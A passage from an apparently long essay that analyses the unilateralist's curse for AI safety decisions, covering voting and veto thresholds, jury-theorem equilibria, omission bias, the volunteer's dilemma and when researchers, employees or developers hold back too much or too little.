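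The majority rule is also best for a fairly wide range around that point. For five members who are each right 84% of the time, the condition for the best $k$ favours a majority when $\beta$ is between about 0.19 and 5.3. Requiring unanimity is best only if $\beta$ is above about 149. Letting any member approve alone is best only if $\beta$ is below 1/149, meaning the expected gains from good proposals are more than 149 times the expected losses from bad ones.

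So a rule that lets one person block a project can be right. If good and bad proposals are equally common and a bad one would do several hundred times as much harm as a good one would do good, a group of five should accept losing more than half of the good ones. Harm on that scale could easily apply to releasing an AI system that might kill everyone, but it is much less plausible for a policy brief. The case for a veto therefore depends on how bad the harm could be, not on any general advantage of refusing over acting. The calculation also assumes that people are no better at spotting enormous harms than small ones. If they are better, the case for a veto is weaker.

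Unanimity also becomes harder to justify as a group grows. With members of the same accuracy, unanimity is the best rule for three people once $\beta$ is above 5.3, but for ten people $\beta$ must be above 600,000. Sah and Stiglitz show more generally that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number required should rise by less than the number of members. A field might sensibly let any one of its first three organisations veto a risky step, but then keep that rule after the field has grown too large to justify it.

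Vetoes do save work. In a hierarchy, nobody at the second level spends time on a project that was rejected at the first. Sah and Stiglitz treat the cost of evaluating projects as central, since without it an organisation could make perfect decisions by having enough people check everything. Saving work may be one reason organisations create so many points at which one person can stop a project. But the saving comes from ending the review at the first refusal, so nobody finds out whether the remaining reviewers would have disagreed.

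### What the lone pessimist should ask

A person deciding whether to spoil an initiative can make the same correction as one deciding whether to undertake it. Bostrom and colleagues advise the potential spoiler to judge the initiative on the assumption that they are the most pessimistic member of the group and that everyone else thinks it should go ahead, because only in that case does their refusal change the outcome.

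Suppose five people must all agree to a project, that it was initially as likely to be good as bad, and that each of them judges correctly 84% of the time. One thinks the project is harmful, and the other four favour it. By itself, her judgement makes the odds about 5.3 to one that she is right. But each colleague's support is equally strong evidence that the project is good. One supporter's judgement cancels out hers, and the other three leave odds of $5.3^3$, or about 149 to one, that the project is good.

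She should therefore refuse only if the harm she fears is more than about 149 times the benefit she would be blocking. Unanimity becomes the best rule for a group of five at the same ratio. Below that ratio, the group would do better if a single objector couldn't block the action, and she can get the same result by not using her veto.

The pessimist often has better evidence about her colleagues' views than a lone optimist does. An optimist who wants to take a step that nobody has taken usually has to guess whether the others rejected it or never thought of it. But when a project still needs the pessimist's signature, she can often see who has already signed. If four colleagues have studied the proposal and approved it, she has little reason to think they overlooked the question.

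Their signatures may still be weaker evidence than they appear. Some colleagues may have signed because the others had, and if all four relied on one person's analysis, their signatures are close to a single judgement. People may also approve a project more readily when they know that anyone can stop it.

The pessimist may also know something that the others don't. Suppose an engineer discovers that a company ran its safety tests on an earlier version of the AI model it is about to release. Her colleagues' approval is weak evidence that the release is a good idea, because they gave it without knowing this. The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone's information is equally good, which isn't true here. She should tell them before deciding anything, if she can. If they still want to go ahead, their approval is much stronger evidence. If confidentiality prevents her from telling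 them, she has to estimate how many would change their minds, and she may reasonably conclude that most would.

This doesn't mean a lone objector should always give way. If all five members consented to everything, they would block no good projects, but they would also let every harmful one go ahead. They could instead agree beforehand to settle disagreements by majority vote. A member who loses the vote can sign and still tell the others she thinks the project is a mistake.

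## The case for a higher bar instead of abstention

An actor who understands the curse can choose to act alone only when an initiative looks unusually good. This is a middle course between following her own estimate and never acting alone. On this view, the curse is a reason to raise her threshold for acting alone, but never by itself a reason to abstain. Abstaining may still be right, but only for some further reason, such as the size of the possible harm.

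### Judging as if decisive

Suppose five researchers have separately found the same weakness in a widely used AI system. Publishing it could help defenders or attackers of such systems, and none of the five knows what the others think. One of them, Ana, leans towards publishing.

Ana's choice changes the outcome only if all four others keep quiet. Like the careful bidder, she should therefore suppose that they do, and count their silence as evidence against publishing even though she hasn't observed it. She can suppose this without predicting it, because her decision makes no difference if anyone else publishes.

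The same reasoning applies to voting. Proofs of Condorcet's theorem usually assume that people vote as their own evidence suggests. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) pointed out in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that such voting may not be rational even when everyone wants the same thing. A vote matters only when it decides the result, and voters can learn something from supposing that their vote is decisive.

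Bostrom and colleagues calculate how the best threshold depends on the number of actors in a simple case. The true value of the initiative comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so good and harmful initiatives are equally common. Each actor's estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The actors all know this and use the same threshold. A lone actor should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four.

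With two actors, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54. In this example, the errors in the estimates vary as much as the initiatives' true values, so an actor's best guess at the true value is half her estimate. An estimate of 0.54 therefore suggests a true value of 0.27, which would be enough to justify acting if she were alone. But her decision changes the outcome only if the other actor holds back, which means the other actor's estimate was below 0.54. Taking that into account lowers her best guess to zero.

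For five actors, the best threshold is about 1.13, as calculated for this report. At that threshold, an initiative of value −1 goes ahead 8% of the time, compared with 58% when the five are naive, while an initiative of value +1 still goes ahead 95% of the time. The five can therefore avoid most of the harm and lose few of the clearly good initiatives without communicating.

The right threshold depends on how many other actors there are and how they decide. If the other four would never publish, Ana learns nothing from their silence, and her threshold should be zero, as if she were alone. If they use the same careful threshold as she does, it should be 1.13. If they are naive, it should be about 3.3, because naive colleagues who keep quiet must all have judged publication harmful. Ana would make an estimate that high for only about one initiative in a hundred, so among naive colleagues this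 threshold is close to abstention in practice.

This makes it easy to overcorrect. A careful colleague who keeps quiet may have thought the initiative fairly good but not good enough. Someone who assumes she thought it harmful will set a threshold nearer 3.3 than 1.13.

### If everyone stays silent

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works through this reasoning using the example of scientists who could publish the airborne HIV finding. Publication is as likely to be good as harmful. Each scientist has a private impression of which it is, called a signal, and every signal has the same chance of being right, say 75%. Publishing a harmful paper and failing to publish a good one are equally bad. The essay looks for an equilibrium, meaning a rule that no scientist could improve on by departing from it alone.

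Acting on one's own signal is not an equilibrium if there are three or more scientists. Suppose they all follow that rule. A scientist with a favourable signal is decisive only if all the others had unfavourable ones. With $n$ scientists and accuracy $p$, the probability that publication is good is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n-2}}.$$

Suppose publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist gets an independent signal that is 75% accurate. If one scientist's signal favors publishing and all the others' signals oppose it, the chance that publishing is good is 25% with three scientists and less than one in a million with fifteen. When all the others' signals oppose publishing, she should therefore keep quiet, whatever her own signal.

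The advice to abstain in effect stops at this step. But the other scientists can reason the same way, and if they do, they will all keep quiet whatever their signals. Their silence then carries no information, so a scientist with a favourable signal is back to a 75% chance that publication is good, and she should publish. Universal silence is therefore not an equilibrium either.

The essay takes its solution from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. Any one juror can prevent a conviction, just as any one scientist can publish. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may still vote to convict once she considers that her vote matters only if all the others are voting to convict. The paper shows that requiring unanimity can therefore lead to many mistakes, both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty,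 and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

In the scientists' version, those with unfavourable signals keep quiet, and those with favourable ones publish with some probability $w$. The rule is stable when a decisive scientist with a favourable signal finds the odds exactly even:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1-pw}{1-(1-p)w}\right)^{n-1}=1.$$

The first factor is the weight of her own signal, which at 75% accuracy is three to one in favour of publishing. The fraction in brackets is the weight of one colleague's silence. If colleagues always followed their signals, each silence would cut the odds by a factor of three. But when $w$ is small, most colleagues with favourable signals also keep quiet, so silence is much weaker evidence. With fifteen scientists, $w$ is about 15%. Each silence then cuts the odds by a factor of only about 1.08, and the fourteen silences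 together exactly cancel her own signal.

Drawing lots would be a strange way to decide whether to publish a dangerous finding. The lottery arises because the model allows only two signals, so nobody can have a stronger favourable impression than anybody else. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) lets the strength of evidence vary continuously. The solution is then a threshold, as in the previous example, and people act only if their evidence is strong enough. Under fairly general conditions, no other rule that everyone could share does better.

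For an individual, acting on 15% of favourable signals may feel much like abstaining. For the group it is very different. As the number of scientists grows, the probability that someone publishes a harmful paper approaches

$$1-\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\frac{1-p}{2p-1}},$$

which is 42% at 75% accuracy. The probability that a good paper is lost approaches

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\frac{p}{2p-1}},$$

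or 19%. Fifteen scientists are already close to both figures. If the fifteen were naive, a harmful paper would appear 99% of the time, and if they all abstained, every good paper would be lost.

These rational actors still have a 42% chance of publishing something harmful, and the essay calls them "still rather lousy". If the fifteen held a majority vote instead, they would make either mistake less than 2% of the time. Careful private reasoning removes the near-certainty of a mistake, but it can't replace pooling what people know.

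In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved that the best strategy identical actors can share is always an equilibrium. He also found that where the best strategy involves chance, as it does here, one actor can change her own probabilities without affecting the expected outcome. A single scientist who decides never to publish therefore leaves the group no worse off on average, as long as the others keep to the rule. If all fifteen do the same, they lose every good paper. Advice to abstain can seem harmless to each person who follows it and still do harm as a norm for a whole field.

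### When abstention does better

Bostrom and colleagues compare several ways of handling the curse but don't calculate how naive actors would do on average compared with a group that never acts. This subsection uses their model to do so, but the calculations are not theirs.

As before, suppose that $V^*$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and write $\Phi$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. $N$ naive actors all hold back with probability $\Phi(-V^*)^N$, so their average gain is

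$$G_N = E\left[V^*\left(1-\Phi(-V^*)^N\right)\right].$$

The average of $V^*$ alone is zero, which leaves $-E[V^*\,\Phi(-V^*)^N]$. Since the distribution is symmetric, $V^*$ can be replaced with $-Z$, where $Z$ is also standard normal:

$$G_N = E\left[Z\,\Phi(Z)^N\right].$$

$\Phi(Z)^N$ is the chance that $N$ further draws from the same distribution all come out below $Z$. The expression is therefore the average of one draw out of $N+1$, counted only when it is the largest. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so

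$$G_N = \frac{E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_{N+1})]}{N+1}.$$

The largest of six standard normal draws is 1.27 on average, so five naive actors gain $1.27/6$, or about 0.21 per initiative. They gain almost all of the 0.40 available from good initiatives but lose 0.19 on harmful ones. With perfect knowledge they would gain the full 0.40, the average of $V^*$ when negative values count as zero, and if they all abstained, they would gain nothing.

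The largest of two or more draws is above zero on average, so $G_N$ is always positive. If good and harmful initiatives are equally common and similar in size, even a huge group of naive actors does better than a group that never acts. The advantage shrinks as the group grows, to 0.09 with twenty actors.

Now suppose that the initiatives people have the chance to undertake are worth −1 on average, with the same spread, so that about 84% of them are harmful. The average gain for five naive actors becomes

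$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v\,\varphi(v+1)\left(1-\Phi(-v)^5\right)dv,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Numerical integration gives a gain of 0.08 from good initiatives and a loss of 0.30 from harmful ones, for a total of about −0.22. Abstention now wins. With five actors, the two policies break even when the average initiative is worth about −0.36, which means that roughly 64% are harmful.

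The case for blanket abstention over naive action therefore rests on a belief that most available initiatives are bad. People in AI safety may well have grounds for that belief in some areas, but those grounds have to come from evidence about the areas themselves, because the statistics of the curse can't show whether most initiatives are bad.

Even where the belief is true, the group can do better than abstain. The table gives the average gain per initiative for five actors. The designated decider and the voters each favor an initiative if their own estimate is above zero. The shared threshold is the best one for each column (1.13 in the first and about 1.6 in the second).

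| Rule | Average initiative worth 0 | Average initiative worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the five may act, each naively | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| One designated decider | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Best shared threshold | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Majority vote | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Act on the average of all five estimates | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.40 | 0.08 |

When most initiatives are bad, even perfect knowledge would gain only 0.08 over abstention. A shared threshold gains about half of that, and a vote somewhat more. Abstaining is the same as setting an infinitely high threshold, so in this model it can't do better than the best threshold. If the average initiative were far worse than −1, the best threshold would be so high that hardly anyone would reach it.

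In the table, good and bad initiatives are similar in size, so if most are harmful, the average effect is harmful too. In other fields, most initiatives can be harmful while the average effect is good. Armstrong notes that most new business ideas probably are worthless, as majority opinion expects, but that a market economy depends on people trying them. The curse can be a good reason for an individual entrepreneur to doubt she will succeed without being a reason for everyone to stop, because the loss from a failed start-up is small compared with what a successful one can bring. Some AI safety projects, such as a new research programme, may be similar. Releasing a dangerous system, by contrast, brings a modest gain in most cases and an enormous loss in a few.

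The two-signal model can include unequal stakes. Suppose a harmful publication would be nine times as bad as the loss of a good one. A scientist should want to be at least 90% sure that publishing would be good before she does it. If her signal is only 75% accurate, she should never publish in this model. This would be true even if she were the only person who could publish, because the stakes alone are enough to rule it out.

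In this model, the curse never requires complete abstention from a scientist whose signal is accurate enough to justify publishing when she is alone. The stable rule for a group always leaves her some chance of publishing, though in a borderline case that chance can be very small. For example, when the required confidence is 70% and there are fifteen scientists, each one who gets a favourable signal should publish only about 4% of the time.

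A developer deciding whether to release a powerful AI system can apply the same test by asking whether she would release it if nobody else could. If not, because a small chance of catastrophe outweighs the benefits, she already has a reason to hold back, regardless of the curse. If she would, the fact that other developers could have released something similar is a reason to demand more evidence of safety than she otherwise would. How much more depends on how many other developers there are, how they decide, and how far they all rely on the same evidence.

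### Can anyone do the calculation?

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that hardly anyone can work out such a threshold. People also rarely estimate the value of a real initiative as a single number that they can compare with someone else's.

The difficulty also arises in voting, not just in auctions. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports a voting experiment in which between 50% and 80% of participants failed to choose optimally, depending on the feedback they received. Their main difficulty was drawing information from hypothetical events, which judging as if decisive requires. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) reviews a range of experiments in which people lose money through such failures of contingent thinking.

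Other results are more encouraging. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions. When conviction had to be unanimous, many participants voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The theory explained individual votes well but group decisions less well. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues in which firms bidding in US federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. These findings are compatible with the failures, since a large share of people can get the reasoning right while many others get it wrong.

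How a problem is presented matters too. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa compared people's choices in standard problems with their choices when the presentation focused them on the cases where their actions would matter. The difference accounted for much of the familiar overbidding in auctions. A researcher might therefore get some of the benefit without any mathematics by asking, "If everyone else who could publish this had looked at it and held back, would I still want to?" She would need to remember that people may hold back for reasons other than thinking publication harmful. Her answer won't be precise, but asking could still improve the decisions of people who, as Lewis and colleagues found, often go ahead when they see only a slight advantage.

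The stronger reply is that a group can avoid the calculation altogether. In the first column of the table, a designated decider gains 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the best threshold, and she only has to check whether her own estimate is above zero. A majority vote gains 0.35, more than the best threshold. Voters don't need to reason about being decisive either. In Duggan and Martinelli's version of the two-signal model, voting with one's own signal is stable under majority rule or a rule close to it, provided neither kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

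A single decider can do better than many people reasoning perfectly. In the two-signal example, one scientist deciding for all fifteen would be wrong 25% of the time, while fifteen scientists using the stable lottery would be wrong about 30%. This fits a remark in Armstrong's 2012 paper that the actors might do better if someone could give them different roles. Abstention is then the right policy for the fourteen who aren't chosen, but only because they know that somebody else will consider the question properly.

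When the strength of evidence varies, the comparison can reverse, as the table shows. In a large group with normally distributed errors, someone will occasionally have overwhelming evidence, and a high threshold lets that person act. A later version of Duggan and Martinelli's paper, *A Bayesian model of voting in juries*, proves that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the group grows, except when the rule requires unanimity and there is also a limit to how strong anyone's evidence can be. With the right threshold, then, a larger group of people who can each act alone may make fewer mistakes than a small one, whereas a larger group of naive people makes more. Relying on this would probably be unwise in AI policy, where even good evidence is often weak.

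Letting one designated person decide leaves her biases and errors uncorrected, and others have to accept her authority in advance. Voting follows the middle opinion, so one extreme estimate can't determine the outcome, but the voters have to be able to communicate. Existing institutions can sometimes serve the same purpose. In the early 2000s, some people thought two studies could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for results that were easy to misuse and to ask outsiders for advice on publishing them. The agreement wasn't legally binding, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped.

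They also warn that letting each country's authorities decide can recreate the problem between countries, since the most optimistic government is then the most likely to allow the initiative. Companies could have the same problem. If four AI developers each set up a board to approve releases, the most optimistic engineer at each company no longer decides for the company, but the most optimistic of the four boards can still approve a release on its own.

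## The case that people already hold back too much

A researcher may be reluctant to act alone even if she has never heard of the unilateralist's curse. She may fear blame if things go wrong, or feel loyal to colleagues who disagree with her. People who dissent can lose funding, a promotion or a job, and in some countries their freedom. Some critics of the argument for holding back think these pressures already offset the curse, so citing it as a further reason for restraint corrects for the same bias twice. They would rather hear about the specific harm an action might do than a general rule against acting alone, because they think people already defer to each other enough.

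In the earlier model, five actors who face good and harmful initiatives equally often have a best shared threshold of 1.13. Suppose they have never thought about the curse, but fear of blame already keeps each of them from acting on any estimate below 1.13. If they then learn about the curse and add the full correction on top of this, their threshold rises to 2.26, twice the best level.

| Threshold | Harmful initiative goes ahead ($V^* = -1$) | Good initiative is missed ($V^* = +1$) | Average gain per initiative |
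|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| 1.13 (one correction) | 8% | 5% | 0.33 |
| 2.26 (two corrections) | 0.3% | 58% | 0.21 |

On average, the group does no better with two corrections than with none. It has only swapped one kind of mistake for the other.

If fear had raised the actors' threshold only to 0.5, they should raise it by about 0.63 more, to 1.13. If fear had raised it above 1.13, they should act more readily than they do, even though the curse is real. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how strong the existing restraints are.

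Bostrom and colleagues accept that where a group is already biased against acting alone, following the principle of conformity would make that bias worse. They still think there is a presumption in favour of the principle, but they expect it to be decisive only where the curse is stronger than the factors that discourage acting alone.

Armstrong describes institutions that restrain unilateral action. He thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because countries would settle the matter through long negotiations. Countries set up those negotiations to solve coordination problems, but the negotiators also share information and compare estimates, which helps against the curse too. Fear of blame, by contrast, makes people slower to act on good and harmful initiatives alike, without adding any information.

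### Testing the principle on history

Bostrom and colleagues themselves write that if one were to "backtest" the principle, it isn't clear that the world would have been better had everyone followed it. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who faced hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to stop them. The group's 2013 working paper gave the example of Galileo, who, under the principle, should perhaps have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

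The published article gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, to the press. Most people with clearance to read them presumably thought leaking them would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept the papers secret.

Bostrom and colleagues reply, among other things, that people may remember successful lone acts better than failed ones, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. That could well be true, but it doesn't show whether lone action did good overall. If one act in ten brings a gain of 20 and each of the other nine brings a loss of 1, most of the acts fail but the ten together still gain 11.

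They also suggest that Ellsberg could have counted a wider group of voters, since many outsiders might have supported the leak. This defends the principle in his case, but it makes whether the principle permits a leak depend on who gets a vote.

Their main reply is that the curse can be real even if its net effect has been good. Perhaps scholars in past centuries were far too deferential to authority. If so, the curse would have moved the amount of independent action closer to the right level, and scholars who knew about it and corrected for it would have made things worse. This reply is consistent, but it accepts most of the critics' practical conclusion, at least about the past.

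Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the restraints on acting alone have weakened in science, because scientists now admire independence and win prizes for originality and for being first. The curse may therefore be more dangerous in science than ever. Critics answer that tribal loyalty and the punishment of dissenters haven't gone away. Both could be right about different people, and even one young scientist can win a prize for an unexpected result and still lose her job for criticising her employer.

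Many of the famous cases are poor tests of the principle. Critics mention Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, but she and the slaveholders had no common goal, so the curse doesn't apply. They also mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false, but people admire him for not setting off a response. Ignaz Semmelweis is a better test. He wanted doctors to disinfect their hands, and the colleagues who resisted him presumably also wanted their patients to live.

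Other cases remain hard to judge. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He kept quiet at first, then told colleagues because he feared a German bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this disclosure started the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

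The past may also be a poor guide because fewer people then could do irreversible harm to the whole world. The critics accept that weapons technology needs particular caution, but they say people already understand its dangers and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. The horsepox synthesis is evidence against the second claim, since the team hoped its work would lead to a safer vaccine.

### What silence is worth when people are afraid

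Ellsberg's colleagues had reasons to keep quiet that had nothing to do with the common good. Some had worked on the policies that the papers exposed, and all risked prosecution. Ellsberg faced charges carrying up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the case in 1973.

This weakens the inference from "nobody else has done it" to "the others think it's harmful". Suppose, as before, that each person judges correctly nine times in ten and that a leak is initially as likely to be good as bad. One person favours it, and three peers have considered it and kept quiet. If all three would have spoken if they thought the leak was good, the chance that it is good is about 1%. But if half of the people who favour leaking would keep quiet out of fear, the chance is 64%. If nine in ten would, it is 87%.

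Fear raises an actor's own threshold for action and makes other people's silence weaker evidence against acting. Someone who knows her peers are frightened should correct less for the curse, even if she isn't frightened herself.

### How strong the brakes are

Solomon Asch's 1951 conformity experiment is the usual evidence that people give way to a group. Asch seated one real volunteer with seven actors and asked them to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but the actors had been told to give wrong answers. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), 74% of the volunteers got at least one of twelve questions wrong. Even those who never gave in often felt the need to justify themselves.

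The 26% of Asch's volunteers who never gave in matter a great deal here, because in a unilateralist situation only one person has to resist. If five people like his volunteers could each act alone, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them would never give in. Pressure to conform that strongly restrains most people but barely affects a few does little to counter the curse, because it leaves the decision to the least inhibited person, whether or not that person has good judgment.

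Fear of blame has been easier to measure in settings closer to AI safety. In *Crying wolf* (2024), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Their willingness to warn, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.56 if their names would be public and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

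The difference is real but modest, and even participants whose names would be public were more willing than not. However, they only had to imagine the blame. In another of the studies, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely but severe AI risk than about a likely but smaller one, though both were equally important to prepare for. They had some reason to expect this, because people tend to think a warning was less justified if the danger never arrives. Caviola and colleagues found this among judges and lawyers too.

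People were also much more willing to warn if somebody else had already done so. This complicates the argument for holding back, which treats the absence of earlier warnings as a sign that warning is a bad idea. The absence may partly be such a sign, but people also fear blame most when nobody else has warned.

### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

Omission bias may also make people hold back. In experiments published in 1991, Spranca, Minsk and Baron found that people judge harm caused by an action more severely than equal harm caused by an omission. In 1990, Ritov and Baron had observed that parents were often reluctant to vaccinate their children. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* attributes this reluctance to parents giving too much weight to harm from the vaccine because they would have caused it themselves, even though the disease was much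 more dangerous.

Later work has found the same asymmetry in many areas. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (2012) compared twelve offences, each committed either by acting or by failing to act. Participants rated the omission as less wrong for eleven of them, and the difference for the twelfth, marijuana use, was marginal. The gap in punishment varied widely. Participants gave an average of 15 months in prison for euthanasia by action and 10 months for euthanasia by omission, compared with 3.3 and 0.2 months for buying sex. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) describes the bias as robust in medical decisions.

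These figures show that people condemn acts more than omissions, but not how much this holds back someone trying to do good. One possible link is that people avoid acting because they expect to regret it more, but the evidence for that is weak. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, a meta-analysis of 59 results from 13 articles, found that people who avoided a decision regretted the outcome about 0.23 standard deviations less, with an uncertainty range that just included zero.

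Omission bias offsets the curse only when one person can act alone. When everyone must agree, it makes a useful project even more likely to be blocked. For example, the useful paper that needs all five scientists' signatures already goes unpublished 58% of the time. If each scientist is also reluctant to cause harm, and signs only when her estimate is above 1.13, this rises to 98%. The same reluctance would have been exactly right if any of the five could have published alone.

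This assumes that refusing feels like an omission, as it does when someone never signs. But a public veto is an act, and whoever casts it can expect to be held accountable. A group that wants fewer mistaken refusals might therefore make objectors give their reasons openly, although fear of blame could then keep some from raising good objections.

### The two-box game

Lewis and colleagues tested over-eagerness and reluctance together. They gave scenarios to professionals and had members of the public play games for money. Three supplementary studies added 847 participants.

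*Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of the fifth experiment, sets out the rules of one of the games. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each player gets a private hint that points to one box and has a stated chance of being right, between 51 and 100 percent. The players all want the same thing but can't compare hints, so each has to decide how strong a hint towards B must be before she chooses B for the whole group.

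As in the earlier model, the best threshold rises quickly with the size of the group. Baldava puts it at about 75% for three people and 90% for ten. Actual players hardly adjusted to group size. In the formula Baldava fitted to the experiment, their average threshold is about 76% for both group sizes when the prize is one cent, and about 80% when it is a dollar.

The table gives the mistakes that would follow if everyone in a group used the same threshold.

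| Group | Threshold | Opens B when the prize is in A | Opens A when the prize is in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 76% | 17% | 18% |
| Three people | 80% | 12% | 24% |
| Ten people | 76% | 46% | 0.3% |
| Ten people | 80% | 35% | 1% |
| Ten people | 90% | 10% | 10% |

With a cent at stake, groups of three act about as often as they should. With a dollar at stake, they hold back slightly too much, and miss a prize in B twice as often as they wrongly open it. Groups of ten whose members behave the same way act far too often. Real groups of ten would probably do worse than the table shows, because players' thresholds differed a lot and the boldest player decides for the group.

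This fits Lewis and colleagues' overall finding that reluctance reduces over-eagerness when few people can act and they know the stakes are high. The critics are therefore right that reluctance restrains people, but it doesn't grow with the number of people who can act, as the curse does. It might even shrink, since someone in a large group can expect to share the blame.

The stakes in the game were small, though. Raising the prize from a cent to a dollar moved the average threshold by about four points, and the prospect of losing a job or facing prosecution could move it much further. The game also doesn't test vetoes, because no player can stop the group from opening B. A reverse version, in which the group opens B only if everyone agrees, would be easy to run and would show whether people are as careless about refusing.

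The results are also provisional. Joshua Lewis (2025), the first author, listed the study as a working paper in his CV, and his co-author Lucius Caviola lists it without a journal.

### Leaving it to someone else

In the unilateralist's curse, adding people makes it more likely that somebody acts, but in the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, it makes each person less likely to act and can make it less likely that anyone does.

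Suppose $N$ people would each gain $b$ if at least one of them did something, such as reporting a danger. Whoever does it also loses $c$, which is smaller than $b$. Everybody correctly judges that the action is worthwhile, but each would prefer that somebody else did it.

If they can't coordinate, the stable outcome in which everyone behaves alike is for each to hold back with some probability $q$. A volunteer ends up with $b - c$ for certain. Someone who holds back gets $b$ unless all the others hold back too, which makes $b(1-q^{N-1})$ on average. Neither choice is better than the other when $q^{N-1} = c/b$. The probability that nobody acts is then

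$$q^N = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{N/(N-1)}.$$

If the personal burden of acting is half the benefit, two people each volunteer half the time, and nobody acts 25% of the time. With five people, each volunteers 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 42%. With twenty people, it is 48%. In the original unilateralist's curse model, five naive actors almost never miss a good initiative, because acting places no personal burden on them.

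The size of $c$ relative to $b$ matters more than the number of people. If $c$ is a tenth of $b$, the chance that nobody acts is only 9%, even with twenty people. The benefit $b$ is whatever the potential volunteer cares about, so for a thorough altruist it includes the good done to everyone else. An altruist who could prevent a disaster by sending one awkward email would hardly face a dilemma, but she might if speaking up meant losing her income and the evidence was unlikely to change anything.

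*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* concedes that acting alone can be beneficial when the person who acts bears the losses. The dilemma gives a reason to expect too little of such action. Under the curse, the person who acts is probably the most optimistic. But if people differ more in what they stand to lose than in their opinions, she may just be the one with the least to lose, such as a tenured professor or an engineer who has already found another job. Her willingness to go first is then much weaker evidence that she has misjudged the situation.

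### Who in AI safety holds back too much

People probably act alone too often when many of them could act, the actor gets credit or money, and the harm falls on others or comes much later. They probably hold back too much when only a few could act, those few would suffer badly for it, and the benefits would go to everyone. Both situations occur in AI safety, so neither conclusion applies to the whole field.

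A researcher who finds a new way around an AI model's safeguards has an incentive to publish quickly, because others may well find the same method and whoever publishes first gets the recognition. Few people will trace any later misuse to the paper, so fear of blame is unlikely to be holding her back much. She should therefore make most or all of the correction for the unilateralist's curse.

An employee who knows that a company has skipped a safety test is in the opposite position. Only a few colleagues know, any of them could lose their job by disclosing it, and each may hope that another will speak. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that disclosure would be harmful. Because these pressures already discourage disclosure, an employee who becomes more cautious after learning about the curse is probably overcorrecting.

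Whether AI developers hold back too much is harder to judge. They are few and know the stakes are high, which should make them more reluctant to act, but unlike the participants in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, they compete with one another for customers. A developer that delays a release can lose revenue straight away, while the blame for a disaster is uncertain and may fall on several companies. Developers therefore probably still need the warning about the unilateralist's curse.

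The first people to warn publicly about AI risked looking alarmist, and Caviola and colleagues' results suggest that too few would have been willing to do so. Once well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton had spoken, the personal risk fell for everyone who followed. Someone who warns now has less fear to correct for and should pay more attention to whether her particular warning is right.

An actor who isn't sure which position she is in can assume that nobody would know who acted, and then estimate the value of acting. This removes both the fear of blame and the hope of credit from her estimate. She can then apply the curse's higher threshold just once. If she would act anonymously at that threshold but not under her own name, she is holding back because of the personal consequences. Those may be a good reason not to act, but they are separate from the unilateralist's curse.

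## When one actor's refusal or withdrawal decides the outcome

A mistaken refusal does serious damage only if it changes what happens. In AI safety, a refusal can be a company pausing its research or turning a customer away, a researcher resigning, a funder leaving a field, or a government staying out of a treaty. Any of these actors may have misjudged what is best, and how much the mistake matters depends on who else would step in.

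### Stopped, replaced or in worse hands

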